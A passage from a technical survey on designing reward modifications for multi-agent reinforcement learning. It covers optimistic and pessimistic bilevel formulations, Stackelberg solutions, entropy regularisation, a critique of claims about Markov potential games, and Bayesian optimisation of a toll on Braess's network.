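The designer's result also depends on whether the agent behaves this way. If the designer pays 1.44 to an agent that always takes the better option, the agent always pulls and the designer gets 8.56, which is 0.44 short of the ideal. The designer loses far more by making the opposite mistake. A payment of 1.01 is nearly perfect for an agent that always takes the better option, but an agent with τ = 0.1 would pull only 52% of the time, and the designer would get 4.72.

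### Why optimism guarantees a solution

The lever shows a general pattern. Suppose a sequence of reward modifications converges to w, and the agents' equilibria along the sequence converge to a set of policies π. In each of these games, every agent's value is at least as high as it would be if that agent deviated. Values change continuously with rewards and policies, so this weak inequality still holds in the limit, and π is an equilibrium of G(w). In mathematical terms, the equilibrium set has a closed graph.

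The converse can fail, because games with nearly the same rewards as G(w) may have no equilibrium close to a given equilibrium of G(w). For example, leaving the lever alone is an equilibrium when the payment w is 1, but not when it is 1.0001. A small change in rewards can therefore remove equilibria, but it cannot create one far from all the existing ones.

This is enough to give the optimistic designer a solution. The optimistic designer in effect chooses the best pair (w, π) in which π is an equilibrium of G(w). Suppose the allowed modifications form a closed and bounded set, every induced game has an equilibrium, and J is continuous. Then these pairs also form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function reaches its maximum on such a set. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) gives this argument for a single agent, and *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in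 generalized multi-criteria games* (Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya, 2026) proves a version for several agents in equilibrium.

The pessimistic designer chooses only w, not the equilibrium, and receives the lowest payoff among the equilibria of G(w). In the lever game, payments of 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on approach the pair "pay 1, pull", which is worth 9. At w = 1 pulling is still an equilibrium, but so is not pulling, which is worth 0, so the designer receives 0. Deepan and colleagues prove that the limit is a solution if every equilibrium at the limit has close counterparts in the nearby games. Otherwise the problem may have no solution, as they show with an example much like the lever game.

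They also prove that equilibrium sets vary continuously at all games outside a topologically small set. But a designer who wants to save money ends up at these exceptions, because the lowest payment that works leaves the agent only just willing to cooperate, and the equilibrium set changes at that point.

Salas identifies one class of pessimistic problems that always have solutions. In these problems, the agent's objective and constraints are linear, and the leader's decision shifts the constraints without affecting the objective. Reward design falls outside this class because a payment changes the agent's objective.

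### Strong and weak Stackelberg solutions

Economists call this kind of problem a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that sets its output first and anticipates a rival's response. Suppose each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one chooses first, it produces 6 and earns 18, while the other produces 3 and earns 9. The rival's only best response to the leader's output q is (12 − q)/2, which varies smoothly with q, so it never has to choose between equally good responses.

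When ties do occur, a strong Stackelberg solution assumes that they are broken in the leader's favour, and a weak one assumes the opposite. These are the same as the optimistic and pessimistic responses. Wei and colleagues compute the strong solution. Their designer optimises the side payments and the agents' policies together, subject to each policy giving its agent as much reward as a best response would, so ties are broken in the designer's favour. They justify this by assuming that agents are willing to help when doing so doesn't reduce their own reward.

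The strong version is also easier to solve. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), it can be reduced to a single-level problem under suitable conditions, whereas the weak version is in effect a three-level problem because the designer must also search for the worst response.

When there is only one agent, there is a better reason than convenience to use strong solutions. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in generic two-player games, meaning all but a negligible set of payoff tables, the strong solution's payoff equals what a pessimistic leader can approach. In the lever game both payoffs are 9, since an extra cent is enough to break the tie.

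But equal payoffs do not make the solution itself safe. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows this for leaders who commit to an action or a random mixture of actions. It calls an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. With randomly drawn payoffs, the optimal commitment is almost always unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. Zero-sum games are an exception, since all their strong solutions are stable.

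Their leaders don't make payments, but the lever's optimum of w = 1 has the same weakness. Raising w slightly only partly fixes this, because at w = 1.01 an agent that doesn't pull the lever gives up 0.01, while the designer loses 8.99.

A more cautious designer can assume that the agent may choose any response within ε of its best one, and plan for the worst of these. Salas shows that this relaxation can remove the jumps, and proves that a pessimistic solution then exists under continuity and convexity conditions. In the lever game, an agent with tolerance ε = 0.01 pulls with probability at least 1 − 0.01/(w − 1) once w exceeds 1.01. The best payment is then 1.30, which guarantees the designer 8.41. However, the designer has to know how large the tolerance is. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) gives a game in which the strong solution, which assumes that the agent breaks ties in the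 designer's favor, performs far worse against near-optimal responses than a commitment designed for them.

### Several agents, several equilibria

With several agents, the optimistic and pessimistic payoffs can stay far apart even when no agent is indifferent. Suppose the designer of the Stag Hunt wants to maximise the agents' total intrinsic reward minus payments, and can only offer the same bonus b to every hunter. The optimistic designer pays nothing and expects joint hunting, worth 10. The pessimistic designer needs a bonus above 2 to rule out joint gathering, and so gets at most 4 when b ≤ 2 and 10 − 2b when b > 2. The latter payoff approaches 6 as b falls towards 2, but never reaches it.

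The gap closes if the designer can use a wider set of modifications. With the free promise to a lone hunter, even the pessimistic designer gets 10. Whether a solution exists can therefore depend on which payments the designer may make.

Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, give a game in which the leader's own choice creates the bad equilibrium. The leader plays its second action with probability ρ, and two followers then play a pure equilibrium. One equilibrium always exists and gives the leader 5 + 5ρ. When ρ is at least 1/2, there is also an equilibrium that gives the leader only 1. The optimistic leader chooses ρ = 1 and expects 10. The pessimistic leader's payoff rises towards 7.5 as ρ approaches 1/2 but drops to 1 when ρ reaches it, so the pessimistic leader has no optimal choice.

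Optimism is riskier still in another of their games. With one choice of payoffs, the optimistic leader chooses ρ = 1/2 and expects 200, but the equilibrium that gives this payoff exists only at exactly that value. If ρ is slightly off, the leader gets about 50.5, while a pessimistic leader would have chosen ρ = 1 and received 100.

Pessimism also requires more computation. When two followers play pure equilibria, Coniglio and colleagues show that the optimistic solution can be found in polynomial time but that the pessimistic problem is NP-hard. With three or more followers, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP. Markov games add further difficulty, and *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) treats pessimistic tie-breaking only for linear games in which the leader alone controls how the state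 changes.

### Requiring a single equilibrium

If the agents have exactly one equilibrium under every allowed modification w, the optimistic and pessimistic payoffs are equal. That equilibrium varies continuously with w because the equilibrium set has a closed graph. All three conditions for a well-posed problem therefore hold when J is continuous and the set of allowed modifications is closed and bounded.

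A designer can try to ensure a solution exists by discarding every modification that leaves more than one equilibrium, using conditions such as those of Wu and colleagues for zero-sum games. But the remaining modifications may not form a closed set. In the lever game, discarding w = 1 leaves only payments above 1. There is no smallest such payment, so there is still no best modification. The designer must also require a margin, for example w ≥ 1.01, and accept 8.99.

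Many papers instead assume uniqueness from the start. Liu and colleagues restrict their convergence analysis to games with a unique equilibrium and treat other games separately. A common sufficient condition is strong monotonicity. Let vᵢ(π) be the list of agent i's marginal rewards, which record how its payoff changes as it puts more weight on each action. If each agent's payoff is concave in its own strategy, the condition is that for any two sets of strategies π and π′,

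Σᵢ ⟨vᵢ(π) − vᵢ(π′), πᵢ − πᵢ′⟩ ≤ −μ‖π − π′‖²,

where μ is a positive constant and the angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Roughly, an option must become less attractive as agents use it more. Congestion tends to have this effect, since a road becomes less appealing as more drivers take it.

The inequality rules out two different equilibria. At each one, no agent could gain by moving towards the other equilibrium, so the left side would be at least zero. The condition also ensures that if a change in w alters the marginal rewards by at most δ, the equilibrium shifts by at most δ/μ.

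To make the lever game strongly monotone, suppose that pulling with probability p costs the agent an extra μp²/2. With μ = 0.1, the agent's best response rises linearly from p = 0 at w = 1 to p = 1 at w = 1.1. The designer's best payment is 1.1, which gives a payoff of 8.9. The agent's response is now continuous, but it has a kink at the optimum, which is awkward for methods that differentiate it.

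Strong monotonicity excludes many of the games that interest designers. In the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag becomes more attractive as the other agent does it more, so the inequality fails. The condition is also hard to establish for Markov games because, as Wei and colleagues note, an agent's value is generally not concave in its own policy. Markov potential games offer other guarantees, but they don't guarantee a unique equilibrium.

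### Entropy regularisation

The gradual response in the lever example comes from a standard change to the agents' rewards. Entropy measures how random a policy is:

H(πᵢ) = −Σₐ πᵢ(a) log πᵢ(a).

The entropy H(πᵢ) is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and highest for one that chooses uniformly. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) defines the regularised equilibrium for one-shot games. Each agent maximises its usual payoff plus τH(πᵢ), and in equilibrium it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ(a)/τ), where rᵢ(a) is the action's average reward against the other agents' policies. For the lever, the rewards are w − 1 and 0, which gives the formula for p(w) above.

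For a single agent, the entropy bonus always makes the best policy unique, even in a Markov decision process. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as its main technical reason for assuming entropy regularisation, and *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) makes the same assumption.

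With several agents, uniqueness depends on the game. A short proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) shows why. Suppose p and q are both regularised equilibria of a one-shot game. In each, the logarithm of an action's probability equals its reward divided by τ, plus a constant. Subtracting one set of equations from the other, multiplying by p − q and adding up over agents gives

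τ × D(p, q) = Σᵢ ⟨pᵢ − qᵢ, vᵢ(p) − vᵢ(q)⟩,

where D is a measure of distance that is zero only if p = q. In a zero-sum game the right side is zero, so p and q must be the same.

In the Stag Hunt the right side can be positive, and several equilibria can survive. If both agents hunt with probability p, hunting earns 3p − 2 more than gathering, so a regularised equilibrium must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(3p − 2)/τ)).

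At τ = 0.1 this equation has three solutions, in which the agents hunt almost always, about 69% of the time or almost never. At τ = 0.5 it has only one, in which they hunt 2% of the time. The regularisation has made the problem well-posed by removing the equilibrium the designer wanted. The designer would now have to add rewards to get the agents to hunt, although the original game had a hunting equilibrium without them.

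A low temperature keeps the regularised game close to the original. As *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) describes, equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the temperature falls to zero and uniformly random play as it rises. If the original game has several Nash equilibria, it remains unclear which one the agents approach.

For two-player zero-sum Markov games, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games*, cite a bound on how low the temperature must be. If no agent can gain more than ε/2 by deviating in the regularised game, none can gain more than ε in the original, provided that

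τ ≤ (1 − γ)ε / (2(log|A₁| + log|A₂|)),

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the numbers of actions. With ten actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, τ can be at most about 0.001, while rewards range from −1 to 1. The lever table shows what such low temperatures can do to the steepness of the designer's payoff.

Entropy regularisation can describe how the agents behave or serve only to make the problem easier to solve. If the agents choose better actions only somewhat more often than worse ones, the regularised problem is the correct one. If they maximise their rewards exactly, the designer has solved a different problem and must check the solution against the original problem.

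### Defining the payoff by a learning algorithm

The designer can also define its payoff by what a particular learning algorithm produces, rather than assume that agents reach an exact optimum. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) does this for a single lower-level agent that maximises its reward subject to a constraint, such as a safety limit. The designer's choice w can affect both the reward and the constraint.

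Let Z be the complete record of one training run, including every random draw, and let θ(Z) be the policy that the run returns. The designer maximises

Φ(w) = E[ J(w, θ(Z)) ],

averaged over the runs that can occur under w. This payoff is definite even if the agent has many optimal policies, because the algorithm returns only one policy per run and the average covers the randomness between runs.

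To improve w by small steps, the designer needs the derivative of Φ, but differentiating through thousands of training updates would be laborious. Saxena and Aggarwal avoid this by randomising the rewards that the agent sees in training. If rewards lie between −R and R, the algorithm replaces each reward r with 2R, with probability 1/2 + r/(4R), or with −2R otherwise. The average is still r. For example, with R = 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. If the designer raises the reward to 0.6, the two possible values stay the same but the probability of 2 rises to 0.65. The algorithm treats constraint signals in the same way.

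Once the record Z is fixed, the returned policy is fixed too, so w influences the policy only by making some records more likely than others. The derivative is then

∇Φ(w) = E[ ∇J(w, θ(Z)) + (J(w, θ(Z)) − c) S(Z; w) ].

The first term is the direct effect of w, such as a higher payment for the same behaviour. In the second term, S(Z; w) is the derivative of the logarithm of the record's probability. It is easy to compute because it is a sum with one term for each randomised signal. The second term pushes w towards values that make runs with good outcomes more likely. The constant c, here the payoff of the untrained policy, does not change the average. Averaging over sampled runs gives an unbiased estimate of the derivative.

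A very simple learner illustrates how this smooths the lever game. The agent's reward for pulling is w − 1, which lies between −1 and 1 when w is restricted to between 0 and 2. If the agent sees one randomised reward for pulling, and afterwards pulls only if that reward was positive, it pulls with probability 1/2 + (w − 1)/4. This is a straight line in w, with no jump at w = 1. If the agent instead follows the majority of many such samples, the curve becomes steeper around w = 1 but remains continuous.

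The same trade-off appears in the general analysis. A longer training run brings the agent closer to its best policy, but it makes Φ less smooth and the estimate of its derivative noisier. The method needs on the order of δ⁻⁶ε⁻² interactions with the environment, ignoring logarithmic factors, where δ is the error allowed in the agent's training and ε is the allowed size of the squared derivative at the end. Halving both δ and ε multiplies the number of interactions by about 256. The method is also guaranteed only to reach a point where the derivative is close to zero, which may not be the best w.

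The method requires rewards and constraints to be bounded and to vary smoothly with w. For every w, the agent must have some policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin, and the simulator must be able to return to earlier states. The agent does not need to have a unique optimum. If its class of policies cannot represent a good solution, some error remains however long it trains.

Saxena and Aggarwal prove their results for one agent. The definition of Φ would also make sense for several agents that train together, but the designer's objective would then depend on their learning rule and starting point. Agents that start at random in the Stag Hunt usually learn to gather, so Φ would give gathering as their response to a payment of zero. A designer whose agents already hunt together would then pay them to switch to hunting, even though they already do it.

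## What do Markov potential games guarantee?

In a 2019 paper, Mguni and colleagues made reward modification in multi-agent reinforcement learning an explicit design problem. They chose Markov potential games because they wanted a class of games in which the designer's problem always has a solution. They argue that a game stays in this class when its rewards are modified, that its equilibria vary continuously with w, and that an optimal w therefore exists. Each claim holds in some cases, but only under conditions the paper does not state.

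### One function for all the agents

In a Markov potential game, one function Φ records what any agent gains by changing its own policy:

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; ρᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; ρᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

for every agent i, every state s and all policies. Φ is called the potential, but it is not the potential of reward shaping, which assigns a number to each state. This one assigns a number to each set of policies. The Stag Hunt has the following potential:

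| | Hunt | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 1 | 0 |
| **Gather** | 0 | 2 |

If both agents hunt and one switches to gathering, its reward falls from 5 to 4 and Φ falls from 1 to 0. If both gather and one switches to hunting, its reward and Φ both fall from 2 to 0.

Policies that maximise Φ form an equilibrium, because an agent that could raise its own value by changing its policy would raise Φ too. The designer can therefore look for an equilibrium by maximising a single function, instead of searching for policies that are all best responses to one another.

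The potential's maximum need not be good for the agents. In the Stag Hunt, the potential is highest when both agents gather. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 3 when both agents defect, 2 when only one defects and 0 when both cooperate.

Mguni and colleagues go further and replace the equilibrium constraint in the designer's problem with two conditions on derivatives: the gradient of Φ is zero, and Φ does not curve upwards in any direction. No equilibrium of the Stag Hunt meets both. If the agents hunt with probabilities p and q,

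Φ = 3pq − 2p − 2q + 2.

The gradient is zero only at the randomised equilibrium, p = q = 2/3, and Φ curves upwards there when p and q rise together. The two pure equilibria are at the edges of the allowed range, where the gradient is not zero but the agents cannot move any further in its direction. The right condition is instead that no allowed small change in the policies raises Φ to first order. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that every point meeting this condition is an equilibrium when states and actions are finite.

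### Which payments preserve the potential?

Suppose every agent receives the same payment Θ(s, a, w) at each step and all agents share the discount factor γ. Each agent's value then rises by the same amount,

W(s; π) = E[ Θ(s₀, a₀, w) + γΘ(s₁, a₁, w) + γ²Θ(s₂, a₂, w) + … ],

so Φ + W is a potential for the modified game. Mguni and colleagues' own proof adds only the immediate payment Θ to Φ, but in this case the claim itself is correct.

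They also let each agent have its own discount factor, and then the claim can fail. Suppose agent 1 switches actions, then agent 2 does, then agent 1 switches back, then agent 2 does. If the game has a potential Φ, it ends where it started, so the gains to the switching agent at each of the four steps must add up to zero. But suppose there are no intrinsic rewards, and the designer pays each agent 10 one step after both choose a certain action. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the payment is worth 9 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2. If both start with that action, the four gains are −9, 0, 0 and 5, which add up to −4, so the game has no potential.

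Payments that differ between agents can also remove the potential, even in a one-shot game. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives a prisoner's dilemma that loses its potential when one agent's reward for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2. A designer may have good reason to make such a change. In the Stag Hunt, the promise of 3 to a lone hunter makes joint hunting the only equilibrium even if the designer makes it only to agent 1, because agent 2 then prefers to hunt as well. But the four gains then add up to 3 rather than 0, so the game has no potential.

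A one-shot potential game remains a potential game under one common kind of agent-specific payment, in which each agent's payment depends only on its own action. Adding the sum of these payments to Φ gives a new potential. For example, a bonus b for each hunter raises the potential of joint hunting to 1 + 2b and leaves that of joint gathering at 2. Joint hunting therefore maximizes the potential once b exceeds 1/2, but joint gathering remains an equilibrium until b exceeds 2.

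In a Markov game, even payments that don't depend on actions can remove the game's potential. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states and two agents, A and B. A receives 2 per step in state 0, and B receives 2 per step in state 1. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state changes if their choices differ. In state 0, A wants to match B's choice and B wants to avoid a match, so for any fixed choices, one of them would rather switch. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues proved that every Markov potential game with finitely many states and actions has one, so this game isn't a Markov potential game. A game with no intrinsic rewards is a potential game, but it would stop being one if a designer added these rewards as payments.

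The same example shows that a game can be a potential game at every state without being a Markov potential game. Rewards within each state are constant, so each state is a potential game on its own, but the agents compete over which state comes next. A Markov potential game also doesn't have to be a potential game at every state. In another of the paper's examples, the agents play a constant-sum game, and at the next step each receives what the other earned, scaled up to offset discounting. Both get the same total over the two steps, so the whole game can have a potential even though its first state does not.

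A Markov game in which every state is a potential game is a Markov potential game if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the agents' actions do not affect the transitions between states. The second is more technical, but it holds, for example, when all agents always receive the same reward. Some games that meet neither condition have an ordinal potential, which rises whenever an agent raises its own value by changing its policy, but not necessarily by the same amount.

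*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) studies games whose rewards and transitions change in response to the agents' policies, and it requires every induced game to have its own potential. A reward designer can do the same by restricting w to modifications whose induced games each have a potential.

Mguni and colleagues also look for modifications that leave the set of equilibria unchanged, so that the designer only affects which one the agents reach. They claim that keeping the total payment Ψ constant is enough. But transfers between agents can change the equilibria without changing the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a lone defector pays 3 to the cooperator, the total is always zero, but the defector now ends up with 2 and the cooperator with 3. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, so the equilibrium moves from mutual defection to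 mutual cooperation.

### Tolls on divisible traffic

In Mguni and colleagues' traffic model, each agent sends a divisible flow through a road network, as a taxi firm might send its fleet. They treat this as a potential game. Let l(f) be the delay per unit of traffic on a road with total flow f, of which agent i contributes fᵢ. The agent's cost on that road is fᵢl(f), and an extra unit of its own traffic costs it

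l(f) + fᵢl′(f).

Yildiz states the test for games with smooth payoffs: a potential exists if and only if the effect of agent j's action on agent i's marginal payoff always equals the effect of i's action on j's. On the road these effects, measured in costs, are

l′(f) + fᵢl″(f) and l′(f) + fⱼl″(f).

The two effects are equal if the agents send equal flows or if l″(f) = 0. They are equal at all flows only if delay is affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of f. With l(f) = f² and flows of 1 and 3, for example, the effects are 10 and 14.

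For an affine delay l(f) = qf + r, Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, give the potential explicitly. Each road contributes

(q/2)[ f² + Σᵢ fᵢ² ] + rf,

and the agents' equilibrium minimises the sum over roads. Differentiating with respect to fᵢ gives qf + r + qfᵢ, which is agent i's marginal cost.

Mguni and colleagues allow convex delays and tolls that are fifth-order polynomials in the flow. If agents pay the toll per unit of traffic, it acts like additional delay, so a game with a quadratic toll generally has no potential, even on a road with affine delay. The game would keep its potential if every agent owed the same total charge regardless of its own traffic, but then even agents that avoided the road would pay the full charge.

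Other models of traffic do have potentials with non-linear delays. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, mentions two: one has so many drivers that each is negligible, and the other has identical vehicles that cannot split between routes. For a few large agents with divisible traffic, he offers a different guarantee. With n agents, a one-shot routing game has a unique equilibrium if l(f) + fl′(f) is strictly increasing and

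f l″(f) ≤ [2(n + 1)/(n − 1)] l′(f).

If l is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients, this permits powers up to 7 for two agents, 5 for three agents and 3 for any number of agents. These limits are exact when the designer may also rescale delays and add constants, because above them some network has several equilibria. A fifth-order toll with non-negative coefficients is therefore permitted for two or three agents with affine delays, even though the game has no potential.

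### Do equilibria vary continuously?

The second claim is that small changes in w lead to small changes in the equilibria. Mguni and colleagues express this through essential equilibria. They call an equilibrium π of G(w) essential if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever w′ is within ε of w, every equilibrium of G(w′) is within δ of π.

The standard definition, which Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he introduced in 1962, reverses the roles of ε and δ. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that every game within δ of the original has at least one equilibrium within ε of π. In the 2019 version, δ can be arbitrarily large. Since the set of policies is bounded, a δ larger than the greatest distance between any two sets of policies always works, so every equilibrium of every game is essential under that version.

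Exchanging the two symbols would not be enough to fix the definition, because it would still require every equilibrium of the nearby games to be close to π. Those games include G(w) itself (take w′ = w), so π could qualify only if it were the unique equilibrium of G(w).

The claim is false under the standard definition. The lever game is a counterexample, since it has one agent and any one-agent game is a potential game whose potential is that agent's payoff. For any equilibrium at w = 1, either a slightly higher or a slightly lower payment leaves no equilibrium close to it.

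The proof goes wrong in the step from values to policies. For a fixed set of policies, an agent's value changes continuously with w, by at most the largest change in Θ divided by 1 − γ. (The printed constant has 1 + γ, which makes the bound 19 times too small at γ = 0.9.) The proof then uses a lemma that if two functions differ by less than c everywhere, their maxima also differ by less than c. The lemma is true, but the two functions can reach their maxima at points that are far apart. When the lever payment rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the agent's best payoff rises only from 0 to 0.01, but its best policy changes from never pulling to always pulling.

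With several agents, even the equilibrium values can jump after a small change in rewards. When the bonus for hunting is exactly 2, two agents in the Stag Hunt may still gather and receive 2 each. With any higher bonus, the only equilibrium is for both to hunt, which gives each agent more than 7.

The proof that the designer's payoff is continuous has a related gap. For a designer who targets behaviour, it assumes that as w approaches a limit, the agents' paths through the game converge to their paths at that limit. The proof needs to establish this convergence, which can fail in the lever game. The existence theorem relies on the continuity result.

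The conclusion can still be reached without a potential. Mguni and colleagues write the problem as a joint maximisation over w and π, which amounts to the optimistic response, so the closed-graph argument guarantees an optimal modification under its usual conditions.

In their January 2019 preprint, Mguni and colleagues allowed discount factors equal to 1. In the version they published at the AAMAS conference that May, they required discount factors below 1 but kept the definition of an essential equilibrium and the arguments built on it.

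One-shot potential games do offer some continuity. According to *Regular Potential Games* (2017), almost all of them are regular, which means that their equilibria are isolated, robust to small changes, and finite and odd in number. The Stag Hunt has three equilibria when the bonus is below 2 and one when it is above. At exactly 2, the randomised equilibrium merges with joint gathering, which leaves two. Such exceptions are rare, but here too a designer who wants to save money will set the bonus close to 2.

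### Truncating the modification

Designers can approximate the best modification with a short power series so that they have fewer coefficients to find. Mguni and colleagues' last claim, stated without proof, is that the loss from this approximation is at most the largest value of a higher-order derivative of J, where J includes the agents' response to w.

This bound requires J to be smooth, but in the lever game the optimistic payoff jumps at w = 1. If truncation lowers the payment from 1 to 0.99, the designer loses 9. The bound would imply no loss, because the payoff's second and higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

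A simpler bound holds if the equilibrium is unique and changes at a bounded rate with the rewards, as in strongly monotone games. If J also changes at a bounded rate, the loss is at most a constant times the error that truncation causes in the agents' marginal rewards and in the payments.

### When does learning converge?

Mguni and colleagues relied on earlier convergence results for the learning step. Leonardos and colleagues later proved that independent policy gradient converges. In this method, each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that most increases its own value, without seeing the other agents' rewards.

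In most games this can cycle, because each agent's change alters what is best for the others. In a Markov potential game, Vᵢ and Φ have the same derivative with respect to πᵢ, so when all the agents take a step at once, their combined step is a gradient ascent step on Φ. Φ is smooth, so with small enough steps it keeps rising until the policies come close to a point where no small change helps.

Agents that use exact derivatives need at most on the order of 1/ε² updates to reach policies from which no agent can gain more than ε. If they estimate the derivatives from experience, the bound is on the order of 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64. Both guarantees require finite states and actions and a shared discount factor, and the second also requires some continued exploration. They also hold in games where each agent's gain is a fixed positive multiple of the change in Φ. For ordinal potentials,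 Leonardos and colleagues show only that exact updates eventually converge if Φ is differentiable, and they give no bound on how long this takes.

Agents can learn with much larger steps than the theory calls for. In one experiment, eight agents chose among four locations and earned more in crowded ones, but if more than four chose the same location, everyone's rewards fell until they spread out again. The theory called for a step size of about 10⁻⁸. The agents learned the expected equilibrium in all ten runs with steps of 10⁻⁴, but did not converge consistently with steps of 10⁻³. The agents' actions affected the transitions in this game, so the result is evidence about how the algorithm behaves rather than a direct test of the theorem.

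Even when agents are guaranteed to converge, the equilibrium they reach can depend on where they start. In the Stag Hunt with a bonus b, an agent gains 3p − 2 + b by hunting rather than gathering when the other hunts with probability p. If both start at p = 1/2, they learn to gather when b is below 1/2 and to hunt when it is above. A designer who knows they start there can therefore get both to hunt with a bonus slightly above 1/2, but needs a bonus above 2 to get this result from every starting point.

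Researchers have since extended the convergence results to other policy-gradient methods, large state spaces and games with constraints. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers games in which Φ matches the agents' gains only up to an error α. Allowing this error is useful when payments are agent-specific. If the original game has a potential and each payment is at most m per step in absolute value, that potential has an error of at most 2m/(1 − γ) in the modified game. With m = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.2.

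### Conditions for each guarantee

The guarantees do not all depend on a potential. The conditions below are sufficient, though not always necessary.

| Guarantee | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|
| The modified game has a potential | The original game has one, all agents share a discount factor and all receive the same payment. Alternatively, agents share a discount factor, their actions do not affect transitions, and the modified game at each state has a potential. |
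| An optimal modification exists | The allowed modifications form a closed and bounded set, J is continuous, every induced game has an equilibrium, and agents reach the one best for the designer. |
| The equilibrium varies continuously with w | Every induced game has exactly one equilibrium, policies form a closed and bounded set, and values are continuous in w and π. |
| Independent policy gradient approaches an equilibrium | States and actions are finite, the modified game has a potential, agents share a discount factor, and their steps are small enough. |

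## How can the designer search by trial and error?

Even when an optimal modification exists, the designer has to find it. The designer rarely has a formula for how the payoff J depends on w, because the agents' response comes out of a long training run. But the designer can always pick a w, train agents under it and see what they do. Black-box methods rely only on such trials, so they need no derivatives or potential and work with any learning algorithm the agents use.

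Mguni and colleagues arrange the trials in two loops:

1. Choose a modification w.
2. Give the agents fresh policies and train them under the modified rewards until they converge.
3. Score their behaviour to get J(w, π).
4. Add the score to the record and update a probabilistic model of J.
5. Use the model to choose the next w, and repeat.

The designer waits for the agents to converge because neither side is generally guaranteed to settle if both adapt at once. Each score therefore requires a full training run, so the designer needs a method that works with few scores, such as the Bayesian optimisation used by Mguni and colleagues.

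### Bayesian optimisation

Their first test was Braess's network. In a textbook version, many commuters drive to the same destination, through either A or B. The road from the start to A and the road from B to the destination are narrow, and each takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. The road from the start to B and the road from A to the destination are wide and always take an hour. A link from A to B takes no time. Taking the narrow road to A, the link, and then the narrow road from B is never slower than the alternatives, so everyone does it, and the trip takes 2 hours. Without the link, drivers would split evenly and take 1.5 hours.

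Suppose drivers value an hour at 8 dollars, and the designer puts a toll of p dollars on the link. For tolls up to 4 dollars, a fraction 1 − p/4 of the drivers still use it, and the average trip shortens by 30[1 − (1 − p/4)²] minutes. At 4 dollars nobody uses the link, and the saving reaches its maximum of 30 minutes. The designer doesn't know any of this. It has tried a toll of 0 dollars, which saved nothing, and a toll of 2 dollars, which saved 22.5 minutes. It now has to choose which whole-dollar toll to try next.

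The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown payoffs as random numbers with a joint normal distribution. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) explains that the designer starts with a guess about the payoffs and about how similar the payoffs of nearby choices are. In this example, the designer guesses that each toll saves 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The designer also assumes that the savings from two tolls d dollars apart have a correlation of 2 to the power −d²/4, which is 1/2 for tolls 2 dollars apart and 1/16 for those 4 dollars apart.

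Each score then changes the predictions for similar tolls. With prior mean m and prior standard deviation s, the updated mean and variance are

μ(w) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m) and σ²(w) = s²(1 − kᵀK⁻¹k),

where y is the list of scores so far, K is the table of correlations among the modifications already tried, and k lists the correlations between w and each of them. After the two trials, the predicted saving is 15 − 25k₀ + 20k₂, where k₀ and k₂ are the correlations with the tolls of 0 and 2 dollars. For a toll of 4 dollars, this is 15 − 25/16 + 10, or about 23.4 minutes.

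To choose the next trial, the designer can ask how much each candidate would improve on the best score so far, J*. A worse result counts as zero improvement, because the designer can keep the old choice. The average of this quantity under the model is the expected improvement:

EI(w) = (μ − J*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − J*)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. In the example J* is 22.5 minutes.

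| Toll (dollars) | Predicted saving (minutes) | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 3.3 |

The designer tries 4 dollars next. The model predicts a larger saving at 3 dollars, but its prediction for 4 dollars is less certain, so a big improvement is more likely there. The trial yields the full 30-minute saving, and the designer updates the model again.

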